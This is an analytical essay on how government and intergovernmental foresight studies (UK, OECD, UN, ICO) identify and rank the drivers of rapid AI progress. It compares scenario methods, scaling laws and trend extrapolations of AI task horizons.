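# What drives rapid AI development, according to foresight and horizon-scanning studies

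## What foresight studies mean by a driver of AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2010s, and governments, international bodies and research groups have been trying to work out what drives this progress and what could slow it. Much of this work is called foresight. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines strategic foresight in *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". A ministry commissions such a study to prepare a decision, and the study does not have to predict which future will arrive.

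The studies name much the same causes of rapid progress: computing power, data, better algorithms, money, skilled people, adoption, and the use of AI in AI research. They rank these causes differently. Some of that disagreement is substantive, but much of it arises because different groups use the word "driver" for different things.

### Foresight, horizon scanning and forecasts

A forecast, in the strict sense, gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system can do a month of a programmer's work unaided. In 2031 anyone can check whether it happened, and after enough such forecasts they can check whether the events the forecaster rated 40% likely happened about 40% of the time.

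Foresight gives up that kind of test to gain breadth. The UK's Government Office for Science explains in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that forecasting models project past trends forward using a fixed view of how the whole system works. That view is reliable for a while but becomes less so as the world changes. Futures work allows for change in the system itself. The toolkit depicts this as a cone that widens from the present, with the continuation of current trends as a line through the middle and other plausible futures around it.

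A scenario is an internally consistent account of a possible future, normally without a probability. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for AI but decline to say how likely each one is. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, also leaves out likelihoods. This is honest, but it means that a factor may decide everything in one scenario out of five without the reader knowing whether that scenario has a one in three chance of happening or one in fifty.

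Foresight and forecasting also overlap. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, made their scenarios concrete by extrapolating measured trends, which is a form of forecasting.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. In British government practice, scanners look beyond the current parliamentary term, according to the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*. In a typical exercise described in the toolkit, each scanner writes a page a week on some development, why it might matter and what it brings to mind, so ten people produce about sixty pages in six weeks. Workshop participants then place the findings on a chart of likelihood against impact and pick perhaps four to eight drivers for the final paper, including some that are unlikely but would have large effects. The toolkit advises scanners to lean towards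 including items that seem irrelevant at first.

That procedure helps a scan avoid missing things, but it doesn't measure how much each item contributes to AI progress. An item makes the list because somebody noticed it and a workshop found it interesting.

### What counts as a driver

The toolkit's glossary defines a driver as a current or emerging trend that is likely to shape the area under study, so what counts as a driver depends on the question. For a health ministry planning hospitals, AI is itself a driver. In a study of AI progress, a driver is a factor that speeds up or slows down that progress, such as the supply of computing power. Workshop participants using the toolkit are also asked to state a direction, as in "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". By that standard, "compute" (computing power) is only a topic, while "developers keep using more compute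 to train each new model" is a driver.

Studies of AI put three quite different sorts of thing under the word:

- Inputs are what developers put in. The OECD describes AI's "production function" with three of them: algorithms, data and compute. Money and people stand one step behind, since money buys the chips and people find the better algorithms.
- Capability trends are what comes out, such as better reasoning, longer tasks without human help, and work with images and sound as well as text.
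- Adoption trends concern how widely and deeply people and organisations use AI, including how much autonomy they give it.

*AI Scenarios 2030* mixes the causes of AI progress with its results. Under one heading, "Capability", it lists compute, data and algorithmic efficiency alongside autonomy, continual learning and interaction with the physical world. Capital appears elsewhere, under distribution and access. This does no harm in a checklist that civil servants use to test a policy, but it is a problem in an account of what drives AI. The Government Office for Science itself notes research suggesting that much of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete may come from the equally rapid growth in compute. Listing "autonomous agents" and "compute" as separate drivers may therefore count one cause twice.

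Still, the mixing makes some sense because results feed back into inputs. A system that programs well can help build its successor, and a product that people find useful earns revenue that buys chips. Hobbs and colleagues describe a loop through adoption, in which future investment could weaken if productivity gains lag or accelerate if benefits arrive quickly. So a capability or an adoption trend can be a real driver, but only through such a loop, and an analyst who lists either as a driver should identify the loop.

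Analysts disagree about which factors count as drivers and which as effects. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, considered rapid uptake of AI for its scenarios but dropped it from the core list as "downstream", reasoning that the number of users depends mostly on what the systems can do and how developers compete. The British scenario team made adoption one of its six main uncertainties.

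### How training turns inputs into capability

Current AI models contain a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which encode what the model has learned. Training sets these numbers by running the model on some data, comparing the output with a target, adjusting the parameters slightly to bring the next output closer, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The total calculations over the whole training run are called training compute. The calculations a finished model needs to answer questions or carry out actions are called inference compute.

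Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Post-training covers what developers do to the model afterwards, and its most important recent form is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error with feedback. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the attempt, and training strengthens the steps that led to a correct solution. This works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Since OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, developers have also had models use more inference compute to work through a problem step by step before answering.

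Pretraining became the industry's main bet because of scaling laws. These are observed regularities by which models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and training compute. A form that researchers often fit to their experiments is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and the remaining letters are constants that come from the fit. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so doubling both the model and the data takes about four times the compute. Hobbs and colleagues stress that these are patterns in past data and not immutable rules. Even a curve that holds exactly describes prediction error, and a further drop in prediction error need not bring an improvement that anyone finds useful.

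The formula also shows why the inputs can partly substitute for one another. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. But if the amount of data, D, is fixed, increasing the model size, N, cannot bring the error below E + B/D^b, so more compute can only partly make up for scarce data.

Developers can also trade one input for another in ways the formula does not cover. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Developers can use compute to produce data by having models generate and check their own practice material. They can also shift computation from training to use. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that step-by-step reasoning methods raised training efficiency by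 almost 90%, while requiring more computation when the model responds.

This makes it hard to say what share of progress belongs to each input. Suppose that in one year training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute has then grown eightfold, or three doublings, and the natural accounting credits two to compute and one to algorithms. But if researchers found half of the efficiency gain only because they had more chips to run experiments on, compute deserves credit for two and a half of the three doublings. Hobbs and colleagues treat the extent of this dependence as an open question, and until someone settles it, any precise division of credit between hardware and ideas rests on an assumption.

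### Three questions behind "main driver"

When a study names a main driver, it may be answering any of three questions.

One question is what has contributed most to AI progress so far. This is a matter of measurement, and the broad answer is not very controversial, though it depends on where the period ends. Hobbs and colleagues attribute most of the progress in generative AI from 2012 to 2023 to larger models, more training compute and more training data. For 2024 and 2025 they add reasoning training and longer computation at inference. The Government Office for Science dates the shift to mid-2024 and credits post-training with the most substantial recent gains. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report, describes a similar shift.

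Another question is which input will contribute most next. The past can't settle this, because an input that has contributed most so far may be close to running out. Human-written text that is freely available online may be one such input. The Government Office for Science notes that it may run out before 2030 on current usage trends, though synthetic data and reinforcement learning may fill the gap. To answer the question, an analyst has to forecast how far each input can still grow and how much progress a further unit of it will bring.

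Scenario builders look for factors that are both very important and hard to predict, which they call critical uncertainties. In the toolkit's method, workshop participants place every driver on a chart of importance against certainty. They use the important, uncertain drivers to build scenarios. Important drivers that are certain, which the toolkit's glossary calls predetermined elements, go on a list of things to act on now. A driver is therefore left off the final list of critical uncertainties if everyone agrees its course is settled, even if they also agree it is very important, because it doesn't distinguish one scenario from another.

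The supply of chips ranks differently under each question. As a driver of past progress, it belongs at or near the top. According to figures used by Hobbs and colleagues, the compute behind frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. All of that compute ran on chips, as did the reinforcement learning and longer inference of the past few years.

Electricity may matter more in the future. The same paper cites estimates suggesting that by 2030 developers could carry out training runs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and that power would begin to limit further growth around then. Other constraints might take effect at a similar time or later, so power may not be the first limit. If it is, the supply of electricity becomes the driver to watch, because extra chips add little without power to run them.

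Analysts who take the risk of a war or blockade seriously will treat chips as a critical uncertainty and build a scenario on them, because the supply chain is highly concentrated and runs through Taiwan. If they assume instead that supply will grow steadily, they will class chips as important and certain. In one of the Government Office for Science's five futures, for example, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of compute, so progress slows after 2028.

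A study can also leave chips off its list of drivers for reasons unrelated to certainty. The Centre for Future Generations cut its list from 25 factors to nine, aiming to keep the nine as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped both an easing of chip shortages and a disruption of supply from Taiwan as "upstream", because they act through other factors, such as whether AI comes to automate AI research. Yet in its notes on the Taiwan case, the think tank warns of a possible global economic crisis and a serious setback to the growth of compute. It believes chips matter, so the nine factors should not be read as a ranking by importance.

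### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence on drivers comes from five kinds of study with different strengths. Scenario exercises combine critical uncertainties into contrasting futures and are most useful for examining what is both important and unsettled. Horizon scans collect early signs of change from many sources and are best at finding drivers that nobody had listed. In Delphi panels, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, which shows where informed opinion converges and where it stays split. Surveys of AI researchers question a much larger group once and can quantify how the field weighs one input against another. Trend studies measure quantities such as training compute over time and give the most reliable account of the past.

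People who measure trends in AI also use them to look ahead. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles trend data, starts from the position that compute scaling is the key to AI progress, with algorithms and data as other crucial factors. This claim covers both past and future progress, but the historical data directly support it only for the past.

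## What scenario exercises identify as drivers

Past data can't show which inputs to AI will keep growing, so governments and research groups have written scenarios for what would happen if those inputs do or don't grow. The British government ran the same exercise in 2023 and 2026, so readers can compare the first round with later events. The OECD published its own scenarios in February 2026.

### The British exercise of 2023

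British officials built their first AI scenarios in a hurry to have them ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The full report, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), came out in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in workshops or reviewed drafts.

The project team first drew up a list of 27 separate uncertainties, then grouped them into five critical uncertainties:

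- capability, meaning what AI systems can do, including whether they act on their own and improve themselves
- ownership, access and constraints, meaning who controls AI, how open it is, and how scarce compute, data and investment are
- safety
- the level and distribution of use
- the geopolitical context, including conflict and the supply chains that cross borders

The group about ownership therefore included most of the inputs to AI development, including levels of investment, access to data and limits on compute. It also covered market structure and the choice between open and closed models.

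For each of the five factors, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, developers have built an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at least as well as people on most cognitive tasks. It can also improve itself and set its own goals. The team conceded that two outcomes per factor was unrealistically simple, but it needed to keep the number of combinations manageable.

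Five factors with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. To narrow these down, the team used impact mapping and general morphological analysis. In the latter, analysts list the possible outcomes of several factors, compare them two at a time, and discard any combination containing two outcomes that could not occur together. Five factors form ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so this takes 40 comparisons.

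Comparing outcomes in pairs is no quicker than reading 32 short descriptions, but each comparison is a much simpler question, and a single "no" removes many scenarios. If the team had decided that very capable AI could not coexist with low use, for example, it would have struck out 8 of the 32 scenarios, because the other three factors could each still take either value (2 × 2 × 2). The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 combinations but only 405 comparisons.

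The British team was left with 13 combinations, and experts voted on which were diverse and interesting enough to keep. Five survived.

General morphological analysis only identifies which outcomes contradict each other. Two outcomes can be compatible because one causes the other, because something else causes both, or because they are unrelated. The results also depend on what the analysts already believe about which outcomes are compatible.

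The finished scenarios show the problem with combining scarcity and corporate control in one scale for access. "AI Disappoints" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both have the lowest possible access score, which the team defined partly by a constrained supply of data, chips and algorithms. Yet AI Disappoints has the lowest score for capability and Knife's Edge has the highest. Readers can't tell from these scores how scarce inputs affect AI progress, because a few companies could control AI very tightly even if they had all the chips they wanted.

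### What the 2026 edition changed

The June 2026 edition largely fixed this. The Government Office for Science moved constraints into the capability group, reasoning that they are more directly connected to capability. It also separated labour displacement from adoption, since a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. That made six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

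Separating out labour displacement makes the scenarios more useful to an employment ministry but does little to explain what drives AI. Job losses are an effect of AI, and would become a driver only if, say, voters who had lost work pressed governments to restrict it.

The team describes revising the existing set of scenarios rather than running a new round of elimination on the 64 combinations that six factors with two outcomes each would give. It rewrote all five and sorted them by the pace of progress. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues at its recent pace in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates sharply in "Take-Off".

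The 2026 set no longer includes a future that combines top scores for capability and access. The 2023 set had one, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which developers release extremely capable models openly. In the 2026 set, the only future with a top score for distribution is "Open Frontier", where progress slows. The team reasons that rapid progress takes amounts of compute and data that few companies can afford, while a slowdown gives everyone else time to catch up, though it adds that neither effect is guaranteed. This view is reasonable, but the team used it to write the scenarios, so the scenarios can't count as evidence for it.

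### The evidence behind the British scenarios

An annex to the 2026 edition sets out the evidence for each uncertainty. On compute, it gives reasons to expect both growth and a slowdown. If the trend since 2020 continues, clusters of AI chips in 2028 could be up to 20 times as powerful as today's. But each larger model may take longer to develop, which would delay investors' returns and could discourage them from investing. Growth in compute would then slow even without a shortage of chips or electricity.

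A physical shortage of chips is also possible. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, and one American company, Nvidia, holds 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on. The team describes the supply chain as vulnerable to single points of failure.

The team considers the quality and type of data as well as its quantity. If general text on the public internet runs out, developers could become more dependent on specialised datasets from fields such as healthcare, science and public administration, which people have to curate and maintain over many years. Images and audio may help make up the shortfall, and training models to reason needs less human-made data. Copyright holders have also brought costly lawsuits against developers, and if courts or publishers restrict access to good data, the companies with the most money will find it easiest to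 get.

The annex notes that better algorithms make models cheaper to train and run. It also raises the possibility that the transformer, the design underlying current language models, has fundamental limits. If it does, developers may need a new kind of model, and the team thinks AGI could then arrive well after 2030. The arrival of an invention can't be extrapolated, as a steady gain in efficiency might be, so the two uncertainties need separate treatment.

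The team also considers AI-assisted AI research, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. To automate the whole process, AI systems would probably have to come up with original ideas and master tasks whose results are hard to check. If they couldn't, human decisions would become the slowest step in an otherwise automated laboratory.

In the annex, the team assumes that the futures with high adoption and many job losses involve some combination of faster investment in computing infrastructure, continued exponential growth in the total power of the world's AI chips, and continued gains in pretraining efficiency. The team calls these assumptions highly uncertain and recommends further modelling of the technical limits.

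### What slows and speeds progress in the five futures

In Slow Burn, developers can't get enough compute after 2028, current model designs stop yielding large improvements, and good datasets for many specialised kinds of work are scarce. During a market correction in 2028, credit shrinks, many start-ups collapse, and the leading developers turn towards building infrastructure and making products from existing models. The team doesn't list the correction among the causes of slower progress, but it very likely contributes, since the annex describes capital as essential to the largest training runs.

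In Open Frontier, the cause lies outside the technology. Conflict in East Asia and export controls cut the supply of chips, so businesses switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which need less compute in this scenario. The leading companies' valuations then fall, and a wider market correction follows.

The chip shortage in Open Frontier holds back the most advanced models much more than it holds back adoption. Adoption scores 3 out of 5 there, against 1 in Slow Burn, where compute is no obstacle to adoption. Public opposition, unreliable systems, legal liability and organisations that are slow to adapt limit use in Slow Burn. A chip shortage can therefore slow progress on the most advanced models without stopping businesses from using AI, if cheaper models are good enough for most of their work.

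Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe what AI can do in 2030 in almost the same words, and both have the lowest capability score. The team appears to have chosen a level of capability first and then supplied two explanations for it. This is sensible if the aim is to test policies against a slowdown, whatever its cause. But readers can't use the scenarios to judge whether a conflict over Taiwan would slow AI more than a shortage of specialised data would.

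In the two futures where progress continues, the gains come from larger models of the current kind, more efficient algorithms and better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and organise its work). AI systems in these futures already do much of the research on new AI, but with diminishing returns because compute and high-quality data are limited. In Take-Off, the same gains occur, and automated research also sets off rapid self-improvement.

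Whether progress merely continues or becomes explosive depends on whether automated research can overcome the limits on compute and data. In Take-Off, companies address the data limit by spending billions on synthetic data and paying people to record their screens while doing tasks that AI still does poorly. For compute, the scenario relies mainly on a general assumption that investment accelerates. This is the weakest part of the scenario, because in the neighbouring futures, diminishing returns caused by a compute shortage hold back automated research.

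Electricity features mainly in one of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth, where demand for AI exceeds what the power grid and data centres can supply, and organisations have to ration their use. But the team warns that the compute, data, energy and infrastructure needed for widespread use could be a serious constraint in many futures.

### How the 2023 account compares with events

In its 2023 exercise, the Government Office for Science listed four "drivers of change with more certainty", developments that it expected to some extent in the background of all five futures. Unlike the scenarios themselves, this list can be checked for accuracy, as a forecast can. Two of the four drivers relate directly to the pace of AI.

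The first was that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, which they did. The team gave scaling as the reason. Bigger models had generally been better, and industry experts expected the next generation to use ten times as much compute. The team also reported that experts did not see shortages of compute or data as an immediate concern, and this proved correct too.

But the explanation was incomplete, because the 2023 list doesn't mention post-training and step-by-step reasoning, which were behind the largest recent gains. The team had noted elsewhere that reinforcement learning was helping to improve models, but nobody was confident about it. People asked in 2023 to name the main driver of the next three years would probably have said "more compute and data for pretraining", which was only partly right.

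The second entry was that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier. The team expected academic and open-source developers to remain short of funding, and thought the leading companies would quickly catch up with any breakthrough elsewhere. Three years later, a small group of companies still dominates. But in January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a system it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. The Government Office for Science now estimates that open-weight models match the best closed ones after about three months. Funding was a lower barrier than the 2023 team expected, and one likely reason is that efficient algorithms can partly replace expensive compute.

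Events also raised the low end of the scale. In 2023, the low extreme for capability in 2030 was a system limited to "call and response". By 2026, developers were already selling agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The research group METR measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. According to the 2026 edition, the time horizon for software tasks at a success rate of about 50% rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

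The lowest capability score in the new edition describes AI that writes nearly all code. The team also replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because it judged that AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The original 2023 range was supposed to cover the plausible outcomes up to 2030, but its lower end was out of date in less than three years. This suggests that the 2023 exercise underestimated how quickly the drivers would take effect, even though it named most of them.

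### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues built the OECD's scenarios from a literature review, interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and several foresight techniques, including driver mapping, which sets out the factors that could speed up or slow down progress. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the draft scenarios. The analysis uses information up to October 2025.

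The nine interviewees included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eight worked at universities, one worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and none worked for a company that trains frontier models.

The interviews provide limited evidence about drivers. Hobbs and colleagues asked eight questions, mostly about what AI systems would be able to do by 2030, what they would still be unable to do and when they might surpass people. The researchers did not ask which input matters most. The key uncertainties the experts raised concern capabilities and methods, such as whether current approaches will plateau and whether better reasoning will extend to long and complex plans, rather than money, chips or electricity. The paper's account of inputs seems to rest mainly on published research.

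That account has four parts:

- **Compute and data.** Developers could probably keep scaling both until 2030, but this would take unprecedented amounts of money and power, and possibly a lot of water. Concerns about water have already interrupted one data centre project in Chile, although some newer designs need no fresh supply. Investors will also pay for scaling only while it brings returns.
- **Algorithmic efficiency.** Past gains could continue, slow down because researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or speed up with a new invention.
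- **AI-assisted AI research.** Developers already use AI to write code and improve algorithms, but trials of coding assistants disagree even on whether they make programmers faster.
- **Social, economic and institutional factors.** These include regulation, economic conditions, adoption, public opinion and geopolitics.

Many of the factors in the last group may well be important, but Hobbs and colleagues can't yet tell whether they would speed up or slow down AI development. If a few companies hold most of the money, chips and talent, they might advance faster by pooling resources or more slowly because fewer approaches are tried. Geopolitical division might cut developers off from chips, or it might prompt governments to spend heavily on their own AI.

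Even the evidence on compute, the best-established driver, had become hard to interpret by 2025. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged $150 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with $10 for the earlier GPT-4o. Users on a public comparison site did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, but it scored substantially higher on a range of benchmarks, as did GPT-5 later that year.

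Hobbs and colleagues suggest that users may have been reacting to a model's tone, and that many people never ask questions hard enough to reveal the improvement. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-5, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is a test of the scaling laws.

The four scenarios make different assumptions about these inputs. The last column gives the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate.

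| Scenario | What happens to the inputs | Historical comparison | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Larger models and more reasoning training stop paying off, or compute and data stop growing, or investment collapses; no major invention comes to the rescue | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | More compute and training still help, but less than before; investors see lower returns, and energy, data or infrastructure run short | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | 2 days |
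| Progress Continues | Compute and data keep growing at current rates, and either scaling keeps paying off or new algorithms keep up the pace | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Scaling continues, researchers make new breakthroughs, and AI contributes more and more to AI research | The cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 | More than 1 month |

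One serious failure may not be enough to stall AI progress, because inputs can partly replace one another. A lasting stall also requires that nobody finds a major new method. Hobbs and colleagues count this requirement against the stalling scenario because, on past trends, some useful innovation before 2030 is likely. The table therefore does not show that a stall is easier to bring about than an acceleration, even though an acceleration requires several things to go right.

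They raise a similar difficulty for the accelerating scenario. AI that writes software faster may still have to wait for electricity or for chips to run experiments on, and new ideas may become harder to find. The main argument for Progress Slows is cost. Each generation of OpenAI's models has used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and investors can't finance such increases indefinitely without large returns. But the five highest-spending American companies were on course to invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026, so they evidently expected such returns or needed the capacity to serve customers.

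### How the OECD turned its scenarios into numbers

Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated the horizons in the table from a trend. In 2025, AI systems could complete software tasks of about two hours, and this length had been doubling every seven months. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more, and in Progress Continues, the doubling time stays constant. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10% less time.

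The arithmetic is simple to reconstruct. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T(rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1) months.

There are about 57 months between autumn 2025 and mid-2030. If T = 7 months and r = 1.3, there is time for 4.7 doublings, which lengthen a two-hour horizon to a little over two days, counting 24 hours to the day. With r = 1, the formula reduces to nT, and there is time for 8.1 doublings, which give a horizon of about 24 days. With r = 0.9, there is time for 16 doublings, which give a horizon of around 15 years.

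Hobbs and colleagues wisely report this last result only as "more than 1 month". When r is 0.9, infinitely many doublings take only 70 months, so the formula predicts an unlimited horizon within six years of the start, which should not be taken literally.

Almost all of the difference between slow and explosive progress comes from r, and none of the inputs appears in the formula. The 30% and the 10% are assumptions that make the scenarios easier to picture, not estimates of how an electricity shortage or a fall in investment would affect progress.

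The 12-hour horizon measured in February 2026 is already three times the one that the OECD's stalling scenario gives for 2030. This is a single measure, covering software tasks at a modest success rate, and progress could still stall at a higher level. But at least in software, AI has already advanced beyond the scenario, in which it stays close to its 2025 abilities.

Hobbs and colleagues asked the nine experts what they expected by 2030, and the answers matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. But every expert considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030, while others doubted it would match them even decades later.

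To predict the pace of AI, an expert would need to know how fast each input will grow and how much progress it will produce. The experts have little confidence in their predictions, so they are probably unsure of at least one of these, and perhaps both.

### How far the exercises agree

The British and OECD exercises name nearly the same drivers, but the two are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is one of the outside experts the British team thanks for advice or review. The AI Security Institute helped produce the 2026 British edition, and the OECD interviewed one of the institute's staff. Both teams also rely heavily on data from METR and Epoch AI, so if those data are misleading, both exercises will be wrong in the same way.

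| Driver | Government Office for Science, 2023 exercise | Government Office for Science, 2026 edition | Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Continued scaling fairly certain in the short term; constraints grouped with ownership | Part of capability; a shortage slows progress in Slow Burn and Open Frontier | Uncertain input, with power, water and money as possible limits |
| Data | Grouped with ownership | Part of capability; specialised data run short in Slow Burn | Uncertain input, considered together with compute |
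| Algorithms | One of the inputs whose supply may be constrained | Part of capability; help progress to continue, while limits of current designs slow it | Uncertain input that may itself depend on compute |
| Money | Grouped with ownership | Part of distribution and model access | Necessary for scaling and dependent on returns |
| AI-assisted AI research | Listed as self-improvement, within capability | Separates Take-Off from the other futures | Uncertain input and one cause of acceleration |
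| Adoption | Critical uncertainty | Critical uncertainty, generally assumed to rise with capability | Affects returns and therefore investment |
| Geopolitics | Critical uncertainty | Critical uncertainty; conflict causes the slowdown in Open Frontier | Important, but could speed up or slow down progress |
| Government policy | New British policy left out on purpose | New British policy left out on purpose | Could speed up, slow down or stall progress |

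The most important difference is over government policy. The British team left out any new action by the UK government because officials are supposed to test their own proposals against the scenarios. The absence of domestic regulation from the British list is therefore not evidence either way about whether regulation matters. The OECD has no such rule and counts policy among the possible causes of all four of its futures.

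Skilled people barely feature as a driver in either exercise, although most accounts of AI progress mention them. Neither exercise has a scenario based on a shortage of researchers. Hobbs and colleagues mention the concentration of talent in a few companies and geopolitical limits on access to it. The British team lists AI talent among the things countries increasingly want to control.

The Centre for Future Generations kept its factors as causally independent as possible. Applying that rule to the table above would remove several rows, so the think tank and the two official teams could agree on how AI advances and still publish quite different lists.

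### What a scenario cannot show

The number of scenarios of a given kind doesn't measure how likely that kind is. Progress slows in two of the five British futures and takes off in one, but the experts who voted in 2023 were choosing a varied set, and an improbable future can add more variety than a probable one.

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. Slow Burn combines a slowdown in AI with a market correction in 2028, strong public opposition and a narrowing American lead. All of these together can't be more likely than the slowdown alone, and are probably far less likely. But readers may find the full story more believable because it is easier to picture than the bare statement that progress slows.

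Scenarios can't measure the size of an effect either. The British scores are judgements on a five-point scale, and the 2026 edition gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in one place and a 2 in another. The meaning of a score also changes between editions, since a 1 for capability now describes far more advanced AI than it did in 2023.

To estimate how much compute matters, an analyst would at least want two futures that differ only in compute. No pair in either set comes close. Even such a pair would not settle the question, because its writers would have chosen the gap in capability between the two futures.

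## What horizon scans and international expert panels single out

The scenario teams narrowed their drivers down to a handful, whereas horizon scanners ask a wide range of people what else belongs on the list and accept weaker evidence for each entry. The Scientific Advisory Board, a group of about 15 scientists that the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) set up in August 2023, consults one of the widest ranges of people.

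### The United Nations scan

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) draws on the views of 192 scientists and technologists, including experts from the board's 11 affiliated scientific networks. They were asked where science and technology would most likely affect the UN's work over the next 12 months and the next five years. The board presents the results as an aid to preparation, not as predictions.

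Contributors could submit their views through an online form that took ten minutes to fill in, according to the Global Young Academy's *SAB 2026 Horizon Survey*, a notice that shared the link with researchers. Each year, according to the United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), United Nations University staff also consult board members, the networks and outside experts. They work with the Secretary-General's office to condense the replies into trends and draft a report, which the office presents to the UN's senior managers. The programme's report describes the sorting only as a synthesis using the latest scanning methods, so it is unclear whether a topic rose because many people named it or because the drafters thought it important.

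Ten minutes is enough for a scientist to name a development and say why it matters, but leaves little time to compare its effect with that of other developments. The 192 contributors also covered biotechnology, energy and environmental science, so the total is a poor guide to how many of them know AI well.

The board's main finding on AI is a shift from separate tools to "system-level infrastructures", which it sees in research, government, health and environmental policy. A chatbot that summarises an article for a researcher is a separate tool, which the researcher can stop using at any time. When a health ministry runs its patient records, appointments and disease monitoring through AI, the AI becomes part of its infrastructure, and is hard to switch off once other agencies build on those systems. The board considers the main source of risk to be gaps in governance, including slow regulation,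 unequal access, opaque systems and the misuse of data.

All of this concerns adoption and institutions. The board's key messages don't mention chips, electricity or better algorithms as reasons for AI's advance, which makes sense for a scan meant to help the UN carry out its mandates. The finding could still be relevant to the pace of AI through the loop from adoption to investment described earlier, but that is an inference the board did not set out to test.

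A horizon scan can identify technical drivers of AI development even when that isn't its purpose. The *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that tracks emerging research, argues that current AI finds correlations in data without understanding cause and effect. It suggests that AI could improve significantly if researchers gave it a "world model", an internal picture of its surroundings, or a grasp of causality. A chart of past training compute wouldn't show this possibility, and a scan is one of the few methods likely to detect it early.

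### What a regulator lists as drivers of AI agents

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published scenarios for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision. An appendix, *Annex II*, lists eight drivers without ranking them.

| Driver | Evidence or reasoning the ICO gives |
|---|---|
| Cost of training models | A projected need for $5.2 trillion of investment in computing power by 2030; large models expected to need billion-dollar investments by 2027 |
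| Falling compute prices and more processing power | Compute needed for a given performance in computer vision falls threefold each year; better algorithms in effect double compute budgets every nine months |
| Larger, better datasets | Growth in training datasets, helped by synthetic data |
| Venture capital | About $2.8 billion for agentic AI start-ups in the first half of 2025 |
| Fear of missing out | A forecast by Gartner, a consultancy, that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic projects by 2027 |
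| Usefulness in many fields | One in six UK organisations uses some form of AI |
| Savings on staff | An argument that automating whole workflows will pay off better than generative AI has so far |
| Government support | National plans published in 2025 by the UK, the US and China |

The annex's title refers to drivers of the *use* of agentic AI, and most entries are reasons an organisation might buy or build an agent. Only the first three are about what goes into training a model. The focus on use suits a regulator that has to anticipate where agents will handle personal data.

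Of those three, rising training costs are more likely to slow AI development than drive it, because they hold back everyone who can't pay. The ICO itself warns that they could concentrate power in the largest providers. The entry on compute prices rests mostly on evidence about algorithms. Better chips lower the price of each calculation, while better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed, so a developer cut off from new chips would still benefit from better algorithms. The threefold figure also comes from software that interprets images, while today's agents mostly run on language models.

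The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall while the cost of building the best model rises. Suppose a certain level costs $90 million to reach this year, and the compute needed falls to a third by next year. A follower can then reach the same level for $30 million. But a company that wants the best model will probably spend $200 million, because its rivals have access to the same improvement.

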